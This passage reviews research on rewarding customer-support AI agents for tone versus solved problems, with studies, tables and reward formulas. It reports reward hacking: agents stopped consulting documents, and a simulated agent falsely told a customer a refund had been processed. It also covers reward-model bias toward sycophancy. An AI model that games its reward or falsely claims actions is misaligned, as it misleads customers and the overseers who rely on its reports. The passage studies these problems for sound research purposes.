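Rewrites can only correct the attributes a developer thinks to rewrite. A team that removes apologies may overlook a habit of repeating the customer's complaint in sympathetic words. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) uses rewrites to look for such habits.

The researchers train a small language model, the explainer, to read two replies and describe what made the reward model prefer one. Another model then tests each description by adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the description is right, the first score should rise and the second should fall. They use descriptions that pass both tests as good examples to train the explainer further.

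For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's descriptions passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. More than half still failed at least one test, so a developer should check a description before relying on it.

Some of the leads concern tone, even though nobody gave the explainer a list that included it. RM-Mistral-7B, a widely used reward model, gave higher scores to friendly and validating language, which the researchers call "conversational rapport framing". It also gave higher scores to replies that restated the user's details or feelings, which can make a reply seem thorough and empathetic without adding anything.

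He and colleagues then chose six suspect habits, added them to rejected replies as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done, and retrained three reward models. For comparison, they retrained each model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on all of RewardHackBench, where the worse reply has some superficial appeal, and on its sycophancy questions alone.

| Reward model | Measure | Original | Ordinary data | Rewrites |
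|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | All questions | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | Sycophancy | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | All questions | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Sycophancy | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork V2 | All questions | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork V2 | Sycophancy | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

More than half of the overall improvement came from training on more preference data. The rewrites made a clearer difference on sycophancy, where ordinary data made all three models worse and the rewrites did better than ordinary data every time. Even with the rewrites, Skywork scored lower on sycophancy than it had before training. The six habits included restating the user's feelings but not friendly, validating language, so this is only a partial test of removing warmth.

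### Whether a rewrite can change tone alone

This approach depends on the rewriter changing only tone, which is hard to separate from content in customer support. "Your refund is on its way" reassures the customer and also states a fact about a payment. A rewriter told to make a reply plainer might delete it, and one told to make an unresolved reply warmer might add it. If the developer then labels the pair a tie, the reward model learns that it makes no difference whether the refund is on its way. "I'm sorry we lost your parcel" has the same problem, because the apology is also an admission that the company lost the parcel.

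Sample rewrites that Reber and colleagues print from a general chat dataset show that changing a reply's sentiment can also change its content. The instruction was to change the sentiment and "change *nothing* else". A reply about what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do became one about what it is "unable to" do. Vegetables that had been popular choices became unpopular ones. Another original reply apologised for not understanding the question and asked what "task rabbit" meant, while the positive version explained what Task Rabbit is.

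Double rewriting corrects the Task Rabbit error but not the error about the degree. The rewriter answered the Task Rabbit question in both rewrites, so RATE compared two answers and measured a sentiment effect of 0.014. A comparison with the original would have given 0.031. In the reply about the degree, the second rewrite turned "unable to" back into a positive statement, and RATE counted the whole difference of 0.070 as an effect of sentiment. That one reply accounts for about a third of the total effect across the ten samples. RATE's first assumption fails when an error reverses along with the tone.

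The illustrations by He and colleagues have a milder version of the problem. To show how a reply can seem more credible without more substance, the researchers add "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast. But a confidence level is a new claim, and nothing in the prompt supports it. Srivastava and colleagues avoid editing style directly in the main version of CROME, partly because such edits can accidentally change the content.

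These errors do more damage in training than in measurement. A bad rewrite shifts the average in a RATE estimate, but if it is labelled as a tie in the training data, it trains the reward model to ignore a fact. Support replies may be easier to check than general chat because only a few facts matter, such as the amount, the date, the payment status and what the company will do next, and many of them are in the company's records.

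**Comparing claims and promises.** A judge that doesn't know which version is the original can list every factual claim, promise and admission of fault in each, and a program can discard the pair if the lists differ. In the refund example, both unresolved replies should yield the same three items: the $80 refund failed, the card has expired, and the agent has not reissued the money. "We'll sort this out for you" would add a promise and disqualify the pair. Restricting what the rewriter can edit also helps prevent such changes. He and colleagues have a model mark the phrases that express the behaviour and confine the edit to them where possible. A support team could instead lock the sentences that contain facts and let the rewriter change the rest.

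The team can have the rewriter restore the original tone and then compare the claims again. If a date or an amount is missing, the first rewrite probably lost it. This check can miss reversals such as "unable to", which can look fine once the tone is restored, so the team also has to inspect the first rewrite.

The rewritten-back version is also useful in training. If the plain replies all come from human agents and the apologetic ones all come from GPT-4o, the reward model might learn to treat the two tones as tied only in text that sounds like GPT-4o, and still prefer warmth everywhere else. Pairing the apologetic rewrite with the rewritten-back version removes this difference in source within each pair. Mixing in some pairs written entirely by people would help show whether the correction carries over to ordinary chats.

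Support staff can check a random sample of pairs by reading both versions and judging whether a customer would learn the same facts and expect the same next step. If they find no errors in 300 pairs, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the pairs are bad. They should draw the sample after any filtering, because a filter could greatly increase the share of bad pairs. CROME's filter, for example, keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong, which for ties would be the pairs with the largest difference in score. Some of these differences will come from tone, but others will arise because the rewrite changed a fact that affects the score.

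## The case for grading outcomes instead of satisfaction

Methods that subtract, separate or rewrite tone all work better when the team knows which problems the agent solved. A team that knows this can more simply reward the agent for solving the problem and stop predicting satisfaction. On this view, satisfaction is the wrong target. A customer who asks for a refund wants the refund, and their rating is a rough measure of whether they got it that also reflects the agent's manner and the customer's mood. If the company can check its records for the refund, it has little reason to correct the rating.

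In the invented help desk from earlier, a warm agent that solved 15% of problems tied under the satisfaction reward with a plain-spoken agent that solved 60%. If the reward is instead 1 for a solved problem and 0 for an unsolved one, the two agents average 0.15 and 0.60. Two replies with the same outcome also get the same reward whatever their tone, so the KL-penalised objective leaves their relative odds as they were in the starting model, and training doesn't push the agent to become warmer or colder.

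Grading outcomes works only as well as the grader can determine what the outcome was. The less the grader relies on the wording of the chat, the less tone can influence the grade.

### Comparing database records

The graders in the tau-bench family of benchmarks depend least on wording. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent being tested can look up and change records while following a written policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, so apologies don't affect the result. For example, if the customer was entitled to exchange one item, the records must show that exchange and no other change.

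A second version, tau²-bench, gives tools to the customer as well as the agent, because some faults can be fixed only if both act. τ-Knowledge, added in 2026, requires the agent to search unstructured documents. Researchers built these benchmarks to test agents, but a developer could use the same comparison as a reward in a simulated help desk. Tone could still help an agent, for example by calming a customer who then supplies the order number. That benefit would be legitimate because the reward would still depend on completing the exchange.

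The final state of a database doesn't show what the agent told the customer. An agent can issue the right refund but give the wrong arrival date, so the grader also has to check the important facts in the reply. Correct refusals are also hard to grade, because refusing an invalid refund and ignoring the customer both leave the database unchanged. Finally, someone has to write down the correct end state for every training case, which is easier for invented customers than for old logs.

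### Checking claims against records

Many support agents only answer questions, which leaves no change in a database to grade. The agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, for example, answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which gives customers bonuses for inviting friends. It can read the rules and look up a customer's applications, but it cannot change anything. Researchers at the technology company T-Tech therefore grade the factual claims in the agent's replies.

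Human operators had already answered thousands of these questions, but their replies are an imperfect standard for the agent because operators can see records that it cannot. The researchers used a checking agent called Walker, built on GPT-5.2, to split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and look for each one in the agent's own sources. Walker found full support for 74.8% of the claims. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question.

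About half of the unsupported claims involved missing or incomplete customer records. Few seem to have been mistakes, since a manual review found operator errors in at most about 5% of the examples inspected. An agent trained to imitate these replies could learn to state things it cannot check. Walker probably overstates the problem, because the researchers tuned it to lean toward flagging claims. On 100 test examples, it found 90% of the claims that lacked support, but only 66% of the claims it flagged actually lacked it. If those rates held for all the claims, about 18% would lack support instead of 25%.

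The researchers had a model rewrite the operator replies so that only supported claims remained. They then fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to imitate the rewritten replies. It met the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for the same model trained to imitate filtered conversations by GPT-5.5. Both figures are from imitation alone, before any training with the claim-level reward. The researchers suggest that deleting an unsupported claim can remove the part of the reply that answered the question.

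For the reward, they treat the operator's reply as a partial checklist. The core of the formula is

p(0.3 + 0.7c).

Precision, p, measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved in the conversation supports the claims in its reply. Coverage, c, measures how fully the reply includes the operator's verified claims. GPT-5.5 judges both on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers discard greetings and other unimportant parts of the operator's reply before measuring coverage, so courtesy does not raise c.

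A complete, fully supported reply scores 1. A fully supported reply that covers none of the operator's points scores 0.3, and a complete reply with a precision of 0.5 scores 0.5. The researchers cap precision at 0.6 for replies that contain no factual claims, so a reply that only apologises when there was something to tell the customer scores at most 0.18.

The full reward adds three terms:

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × (1 − 0.6v) × w.

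Here q is the share of the relevant help documents that the agent opened, v is the severity of any broken rules or missed needs, and w reduces the reward for malformed or very long outputs. The researchers included q to counter reward hacking, because agents trained on an earlier version almost stopped consulting the documents and answered from memorised patterns. Rewarding relevant searches reduced the share of answers with hallucinations from 32.5% to 26.7%, but doubling this bonus raised it to 30.7%. The researchers think the larger bonus let replies reach the reward cap of 1 with weaker facts.

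In the test, each agent wrote only the next reply in each of 500 real conversations that the company's old bot had passed to a person. The hallucination figure is the share of text answers that a judge flagged for making an unsupported or distorted statement or breaking a response rule.

| Training | Hallucinations | Customer's need met | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
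| Imitating GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Reward for coverage alone | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Reward for precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Full claim-level reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The model trained with the full reward hallucinated least and most often gave a text answer instead of asking a question, passing the customer to a person or leaving the topic. But it met the customer's need less often than imitation did. The "need met" column can be misleading because its judge does not check facts. The untrained model, in the first row, scored highest there even though most of its answers contained a hallucination. A satisfaction reward could have the same flaw, since an invented answer about a bonus may please a customer until the bonus fails to arrive.

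The hallucination rates also depend on the judge. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the final agent's rate fell from 8.6% to 1.5%. All four judges tested still ranked the final agent above the imitating agent.

Support in the records also doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, because the records may be wrong and an agent can misread them. In the researchers' invented example, an agent reads that a status will update within 96 hours and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours.

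### What happened with real customers

T-Tech compared the agent with its old bot, a tree of prewritten dialogue steps, in an eight-day randomised test with about 17,500 conversations on each side.

| Measure | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Experts found at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
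| Average satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative satisfaction ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |

Neither difference in satisfaction was statistically significant, and only about one conversation in ten got a rating. Still, a company that looked at ratings alone would have had no reason to replace the old bot. The experts, who did not know which system they were reviewing, found far fewer errors in the new agent's conversations, and fewer customers had to come back. These real support chats are good evidence that satisfaction ratings can fail to reflect a large improvement in service.

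The new system's results are weaker evidence that outcome grading beats a satisfaction reward, because nobody trained an agent on satisfaction for comparison. The old bot was not a modern language model, and the new system also had revised documents and an extra tool. A conversation can also close without an operator because the customer gave up. The fall in repeat contact makes this less worrying, but customers who give up for good also reduce repeat contact.

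An earlier nine-day trial bears more directly on the effect of manner. For one version of the agent, the reward replaced coverage with a blend of 70% style and 30% meeting the customer's need. The style score measured how closely a reply followed a model operator's answer in sequence of points, level of detail and tone. A judge preferred this version's replies to the final agent's in 74.2% of comparisons that were not ties. With real customers, however, it closed only 78.6% of conversations without an operator, against 84.4% for the final agent, and reduced operators' time per customer by 11.0% instead of 28.6%. Experts found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% of the final agent's.

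The trial does not isolate the effect of warmth, because the two rewards differed in other ways and the style score covered more than tone. It does suggest that sounding like a good operator is a poor substitute for giving customers what they need.

### A rubric for a refund chat

A claim-level reward checks what the agent said, but a help desk may also want to reward what it did. An outcome rubric can combine the two. It lists checkable criteria about what the agent achieved, and a judge or a program scores each one separately. The sample below is for the earlier customer whose $80 refund failed because of an expired card.

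| Item | Evidence required | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confirmed the customer's identity before opening the account | Order of actions in the system log | Total is 0 if not |
| The agent found out why the refund failed | The agent opened the payment record, and its stated reason matches | 1 |
| The customer got the money, or the agent correctly refused | One cleared payment of $80, or the policy clause and the order details that trigger it | 6 |
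| The agent told the customer the current status | The reply matches the payment record | 2 |
| The customer did not have to ask again | No further contact about this refund for seven days | 1 |
| Each false statement | A record that contradicts it | −3 |
| Each promise with nothing behind it | No matching payment, ticket or scheduled task | −3 |
| Apology, empathy, cheerfulness or thanks | None | 0 |

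Both resolved replies from the earlier example score 10 if the customer does not return, whether or not they contain an apology. The plain and apologetic unresolved replies score 3 for finding the cause and reporting it honestly, assuming the customer has to ask again. An agent that falsely says a payment has cleared scores −2. False statements lose points because, if truthfulness earned points by itself, an agent could collect them by saying almost nothing.

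A program can score most of these items from logs. The judge is needed mainly to find the claims and promises in the reply. To limit the influence of tone, one model could extract them as a bare list that leaves out any apology, and a second model or a program could grade the reply by comparing only that list with the records.

Scoring many rubric items for every training reply takes a lot of compute, but small models may be enough. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the good judge needing the least compute was a probe on the activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Used as the reward on science questions, the probe raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts reached 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long. However, the probe learned from GPT-4o's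 verdicts, so it would probably copy any bias GPT-4o has toward warm replies.

### How tone gets back in

Once a judge reads the reply, tone can affect the score even if it isn't in the rubric. In the flattery experiments described earlier, language-model judges preferred the flattering reply far more often than people did. Those judges were choosing the better reply overall, and tone is less likely to affect the answer to a narrow question such as "has the payment cleared?" A check by Xie and colleagues supports this. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with a human reviewer's on 600 criteria and found a weighted agreement of 90.9%. The disagreements were concentrated in soft criteria such as completeness and clarity, and were less common for facts and firm constraints. Tone is most likely to affect items such as "handled the customer's concern appropriately."

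Splitting a judgement into criteria seems to reduce the influence of style. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a judge identify how two replies differ, write weighted criteria for that pair, and compare the replies on each criterion from −2 to 2. A program then averages the results. With an untrained 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, the system chose the better reply 92.4% of the time on RM-Bench, which tests whether style and length mislead a reward model. An ordinary reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million preference pairs scored 82.6%. The data were general chat, so the result may not carry over to an apology from a support agent.

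Before using a judge to grade replies, a team could test it on JudgeBiasBench's sentiment subset, then on pairs from its own help desk.

A rubric can also reward tone explicitly. SPUR, a method for estimating user satisfaction, has a language model read conversations that users found satisfying or unsatisfying, list the reasons and condense them into a rubric. As in an outcome rubric, the items can be inspected separately, but they describe whatever distinguished satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. If satisfied users often say thanks, gratitude becomes an item, as it did in the list of nine signs of satisfaction that Shi and colleagues used. Someone who looks for this tone confound can find and delete it more easily in a rubric than in a reward model.

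Jia and colleagues also tune their rubric to match people's preferences. A language model proposes additions, deletions and changes to a general guide for writing criteria, and the system keeps the proposals that make the judge agree most often with human choices on about 2,000 pairs. Tuning the guide raised accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench v2, from 85.4% to 90.7%. However, the procedure does not separate good reasons for a preference from bad ones. If the people who made the choices favoured sympathetic replies, an edit that gives credit for sympathy would raise agreement, and the system would keep it.

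They then trained a policy with these judgements. It averaged 71.3 on five public benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. Their policy also expressed opinions more freely and sounded less neutral. That change may be welcome in a general chatbot, but it shows that a rubric-based reward can alter a policy's style as well as its accuracy.

The second part of their reward covers criteria that a program can check. It adds γ for each criterion the reply meets and subtracts γ for each one it fails. A support team could use this part to check replies against payment records. The judged part runs from −2 to 2, so with γ above 2, a single failed record check would outweigh any score the judge gave the wording.

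T-Tech deliberately put tone back into its reward. Quality assessors had complained that the agent ignored customers' frustration, and the judge that decides whether a reply meets the customer's need counts unacknowledged negative sentiment as an error. Other checks penalise delivering bad news inappropriately. If the training judge treated a missing acknowledgement as a complete failure to meet the customer's need, coverage would count as 0 and v would be 0.15. An otherwise complete and accurate reply would then earn 0.3 × 0.91, or about 0.27, instead of 1.

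This is still much safer than a satisfaction reward. The agent loses points for ignoring an angry customer but gains nothing by apologising a second time, and an apology alone earns very little. But this does weaken the claim that outcome grading avoids tone altogether. Training also had no KL penalty, so these checks were the only part of the reward that kept the agent's tone close to where it started.

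### Signals from the course of the conversation

Another way to avoid grading the wording is to grade how a conversation unfolds. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* proposes a reward based on how embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, change from turn to turn. A reward model trained only on these changes ranked conversations almost as well as a language model given the full transcript.

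The signal depends less on particular phrases, but it still depends on wording. Embeddings come from the text, so a warmer reply can change the path. The labels can also reintroduce tone, because the satisfaction prompt mentioned earlier includes politeness.

Records of what the customer does next are more useful. A help desk can log whether the customer made contact again, asked for a person or took up an operator's time, without reading the messages. None of these measures is reliable alone. In T-Tech's live test, repeat contact fell while requests for an operator barely changed, from 11.8% to 11.7%. Average conversation length fell from about 15 messages to 8, which could mean faster help or an agent that ends chats too early. Such signals also arrive days after the reply, so they are better suited to audits and the final item of a rubric than to step-by-step training.

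### Customers who believe promises

A developer who wants to train on whole conversations will probably need simulated customers, since real ones cannot take part in thousands of practice runs. The simulation then determines what counts as a good outcome. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents ServiceBench, a set of 2,500 complaint scenarios based on public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and ride-hailing companies.

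GPT-5 plays the customer and reveals the story gradually. Its instructions are to treat any clear promise as a commitment by the company and not to keep asking for confirmation. It ends the chat when the agent has met its expectations, it accepts the proposed next step as fair, or the conversation stops making progress. A judge then scores the agent from 1 to 5 on how it treated the customer, how it handled the process and whether the outcome was fair.

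One sample conversation shows the problem with using this customer's contentment as a reward. A hotel guest had to change rooms at 1 a.m. because a shower would not turn off. The agent says it has processed a $169 refund and adds a $100 credit, but the benchmark has no payment system, so there was no refund to process. The guest thanks the agent, says she will watch for the confirmations, and wishes the agent had explained more. In a real help desk, the same message without a payment would be false. An agent trained to make this customer agree could learn that announcing a refund works as well as sending one.

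Ng and colleagues do not use agreement as the reward, and their results support that choice. In all five industries, customers accepted Llama 3.3 70B's handling more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, yet the judge gave Llama a lower overall score. In retail, customers accepted Llama's handling 82% of the time and Gemini's 59%, while Llama scored 2.67 and Gemini 2.85.

Agents also tended to offer money before they understood the complaint. Qwen3-32B made a goodwill offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when customers had revealed only about 19% of the relevant details. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 31%, and had usually made an offer by its second reply. Giving agents the full story from the start improved all three scores, so they failed partly because they didn't ask enough questions.

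The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on good example replies and later on about 1,000 hand-selected pairs of better and worse replies.

| Measure | Before training | After examples | After pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the customer | 2.85 | 3.39 | 3.69 |
| Handling of the process | 2.76 | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Fairness of the outcome | 3.23 | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Customer accepted the handling | 78.6% | 90.7% | 95.8% |

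The second stage mainly improved how the agent treated customers. More of them accepted the result, but the outcome did not become fairer. The fairness score fell slightly, by about as much as scores vary between repeated runs of other models, so the fall may be chance. The judge was told not to reward politeness by itself, which makes a pure tone effect less likely. Even so, one would expect this pattern if learning from preferred replies improves an agent's manner more easily than its solutions. The experiment is a simulation, and the fairness score is a judge's opinion of what the agent offered.

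A better simulation would include a company ledger and continue after the conversation ends. A week later, the simulated guest could check for the $169 and complain again if it was missing. The reward would then depend on what the company paid, not on how friendly its promise sounded.

### When there is nothing to look up

Outcome grading needs records that many companies do not keep in one place. A bank may hold the payment record and a courier the delivery record. A missing record may mean that nothing happened or that the system did not log it. If the grader treats every gap as a failure, the agent may learn to avoid cases with poor records. T-Tech's researchers used the gaps that Walker found to decide which documents and tools to add. The additions took about a week of tool development and an estimated five days of editing. That is a modest amount of work for one referral programme but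 could be a large amount for a company with hundreds of services.

Correct refusals need special treatment. A customer who hears that a bonus is not due may give a low rating, and a poorly designed outcome reward can score the refusal just as low because the request remains unmet. When T-Tech's reward detects an honest refusal of a request that the agent cannot answer, it sets coverage to at least 0.5. If the refusal is fully accurate but covers none of the operator's points and is scored as a complete failure to meet the customer's need, this exception raises its reward from 0.27 to about 0.59. An invented answer would lose precision, so an honest refusal earns the higher reward. The customer may still be unhappy, and a company that grades outcomes has to accept some low ratings for correct decisions.

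Other complaints cannot be fully graded by checking an end state. In one ServiceBench scenario, a 71-year-old man who uses a wheelchair says that a driver refused to help him and made demeaning remarks. He asks for his fare back, a date for the review and an assurance that the driver will not take other disabled passengers in the meantime. A grader could check the company's records for all three. But he also says that the company does not seem to be taking him seriously, while the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, keeps repeating its offer of a $50 credit. Ng and colleagues criticise the agent's language as restrained and formulaic. The company also owes this customer an adequate apology, and its records would not show whether he received one.

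## The case for keeping tone in the reward

Courtesy is part of the service, so when a kinder reply earns a better rating, some of the difference reflects value the customer received. A reward that removes the whole difference will therefore train a worse agent. For example, a reward computed only from company records gives an agent no credit for taking a passenger in a wheelchair seriously.

The solved cases in the four-cell example support this. Warmth raised the share of top ratings in those cases from 80% to 90%, and it was not hiding a failure, because the customers' problems had been solved. A company that removes this ten-point increase overrules its customers on something they are well placed to judge.

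Giving tone zero points may not keep an agent as courteous as it was, either. If the reward also penalises length, an apology lowers the total because it adds words but no points. Suppose the length penalty for a two-sentence apology is 0.05. With the KL weight β at 0.1, as before, training would cut the odds of apologising by about 40%, even though nobody had decided to discourage apologies.

### What an agent's tone does to customers

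The most direct evidence on tone in customer service comes from Twitter. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Touch Your Heart*, collected customer care conversations from 62 brands, including airlines, shops and technology companies. Crowdworkers read a sample of 500 and rated the strength of eight tones in every message from 0 to 3. The researchers then used the tones of the agent's reply to predict how the customer's tone changed from one message to the next:

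change in customer's tone = α + β₁ · (agent's empathy) + β₂ · (agent's enthusiasm) + …

The table gives the coefficients for the three positive tones that agents use most. The last row gives the share of the variance that all eight agent tones together explain.

| Agent's tone | Customer more satisfied | More frustrated | More sad | More anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.59 | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
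| Passionate (enthusiastic) | 0.39 | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Polite | 0.09 (marginal) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Variance explained | 15% | 37% | 27% | 35% |

Each extra point of empathy went with a 0.59-point rise in how satisfied the customer sounded, while plain politeness made almost no difference. This suggests a company should care about particular kinds of tone rather than warmth in general.

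The outcome is the customer's tone as rated by strangers, not a satisfaction rating, and nobody recorded whether the problem was solved. Agent tones explained 72% of the change in how enthusiastic customers sounded but only 15% of the change in how satisfied they sounded, so customers seem to echo an agent's manner much more than they are satisfied by it. Hu and colleagues suggest that the effect on satisfied tone is smaller because satisfaction depends more on whether the problem is solved.

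The coefficients are also less reliable than their significance levels suggest. In the full collection, nearly 88% of conversations had only one customer message and one reply, so there was no change in the customer's tone to measure. If the sample was typical, only about 60 of the 500 conversations contributed to the regression. Agents choose their tone after reading the complaint, and they probably show the most empathy to the most upset customers. Those customers' satisfied tone starts near zero and can hardly fall, which would inflate the 0.59.

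Hu and colleagues then built a chatbot that could reply in an empathetic or enthusiastic tone, and some of its sample replies show the danger. When a customer asked whether a bank charged overseas transaction fees, the empathetic version replied, "Hi what happened? Anything I can do to help?" The neutral version at least told the customer to contact the credit card team.

An experiment at Uber gives better evidence about cause. In *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) studied 1.5 million riders whose trips had run late. According to the economics blog econlife (2018), the basic design had eight groups: three received differently worded apologies, three received the same apologies with a $5 coupon for a future ride, one received only the coupon, and one received nothing. Uber had money at stake because unhappy riders spent 5% to 10% less.

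The best apology came with a coupon. Apologies without a coupon were less reliable. Their effect depended on how Uber made them, and sometimes, particularly when repeated, they were worse than no apology.

The experiment tested company messages about late rides, not replies in a support chat, so applying its results to a chat agent is an inference. Still, the results suggest caution about rewarding every apology, because customers may appreciate an apology mostly when it comes with something of value, and a second or third apology may do harm. A satisfaction reward trained on immediate reactions could miss that harm if riders notice it only when they decide whether to book again. But the results don't support removing wording from the reward altogether, because the wording affected whether an apology helped.

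### Whether warmth costs accuracy

A developer might still avoid rewarding warmth for fear that a warmer model will get more facts wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher earlier reported that training language models to be warm made them less reliable and more sycophantic. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the damage comes from the fine-tuning itself. A model trained on conversations unlike the test questions (a distribution shift) can get worse at those questions whatever the tone.

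To separate the two causes, they fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 general ChatGPT conversations. They kept the original replies in one version of the data and rewrote them to be warm in another. The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points.

| Test | Llama, original replies | Llama, warm | Qwen, original replies | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original replies | DeepSeek, warm |
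|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

After training on the warm rewrites, Llama lost nine points in truthfulness and DeepSeek lost 23 in maths. These losses aren't evidence that warmth is to blame, because the original-reply columns show as much damage or more. Factual recall is the exception, since Llama and Qwen lost four points more with the warm rewrites than with the original replies. With 500 questions, that gap could be chance, and the test requires an exact match, so it can mark a reworded correct answer as wrong.

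The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Most of the losses shrank or disappeared, which fits their explanation. But when every example was warm, the three models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on honesty under pressure, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it to. In a second version, the tone depended on the task: direct for maths, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. With that version, honesty fell by 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek, and rose by 20 in Qwen. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the case for warmth. This smaller dataset had no version with the tone left unchanged, but warmth in every example led to worse honesty scores than tone matched to the task.

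Reinforcement learning is closer to what a support team would do. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the reward from *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which was designed for emotional conversation. A judge scores whether the model understood the user's feelings, expressed that understanding and met the user's unspoken need. The reward also includes a smaller term for general quality.

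| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of replies to counselling questions, out of 5 | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The losses in recall and honesty are only a weak warning. The honesty test has 125 questions, so a fall of 0.06 amounts to seven or eight answers. The experiment was also a single run of one model, and it lacked the control that is the paper's main contribution. Nobody trained the same model on the same prompts with a reward that ignored empathy, so the losses could come from the training instead of the warmth. For the reward's quality term, the judge assessed accuracy without a reference answer, which a support team could supply from its records.

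None of these models answered support chats, but the results suggest that rewarding warmth doesn't have to make a help-desk agent less accurate. They also suggest that a team should test for a loss of accuracy by comparing the agent with one from a tone-neutral training run.

### Whether an apology predicts what the agent does next

An apology normally implies that the speaker will try to put things right. If that held for language models, a reward could reasonably treat an apology as a small sign that a repair will follow. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested the connection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

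Every model played against a copy of itself. The researchers told each player how the previous round had ended and asked whether it wanted to apologise. Both players saw each other's answers before choosing their next moves.

After defecting against a cooperating partner, Claude Opus 4.8 was more likely to cooperate next if it apologised (about 73% of cases) than if it did not (41%). After both players had defected, Mistral Large 3 was less likely to cooperate if it apologised (about 49%) than if it did not (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting and then nearly always cooperated, so there were almost no cases without an apology for comparison.

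In a second experiment, an apologising model could take on some of its partner's penalty, so that apologising left it worse off. The table covers rounds in which the model had just defected against a cooperating partner.

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Model then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
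| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

When Claude apologised without paying, both players cooperated in 9 of 16 cases, more often than when it paid. But the models chose when to apologise and pay, so these are only associations. The payments also did not count towards any later score, and a game between copies of a model is very different from serving a customer who is waiting for a refund.

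Still, the results are a good reason not to treat an apology as evidence of a repair. The connection between the two varied across models even before anyone rewarded them for apologising, and a reward for apologies would reinforce them whether or not a repair followed. If tone stays in the reward, it has to be scored as courtesy, separately from the repair.

### Rewards that keep tone but limit it

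One way to keep tone in the reward is to score it separately instead of leaving it inside predicted satisfaction. The team can then see how much of the reward comes from tone and change its weight for different kinds of contact. The score needs a reliable judge. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found that people disagree when they rate a reply's empathy on a five-point scale but tend to agree on which of two replies to the same question is more empathetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people's choices 80% of the time and GPT-4o 78%. An older automatic warmth score matched them only 31% of the time, so using it could reward the colder reply. Scoring replies in pairs also suits training methods that compare several replies to the same prompt.

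The team then has to decide how tone and resolution combine. Let s be 1 if the agent solved the problem and 0 if it did not, and let q be the satisfaction reward from the four-cell example. Three simple designs are:

- a weighted sum, R = 0.5s + 0.5q;
- a gate, R = s · q, which pays nothing unless the agent solved the problem;
- a capped bonus, R = s · (1 + min(0.05, b · t)), where t is the separate tone score and b its weight.

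The table assumes that a warm reply reaches the cap and a plain one has a tone score of zero.

| | Satisfaction alone | Weighted sum | Gate | Capped bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved, warm | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
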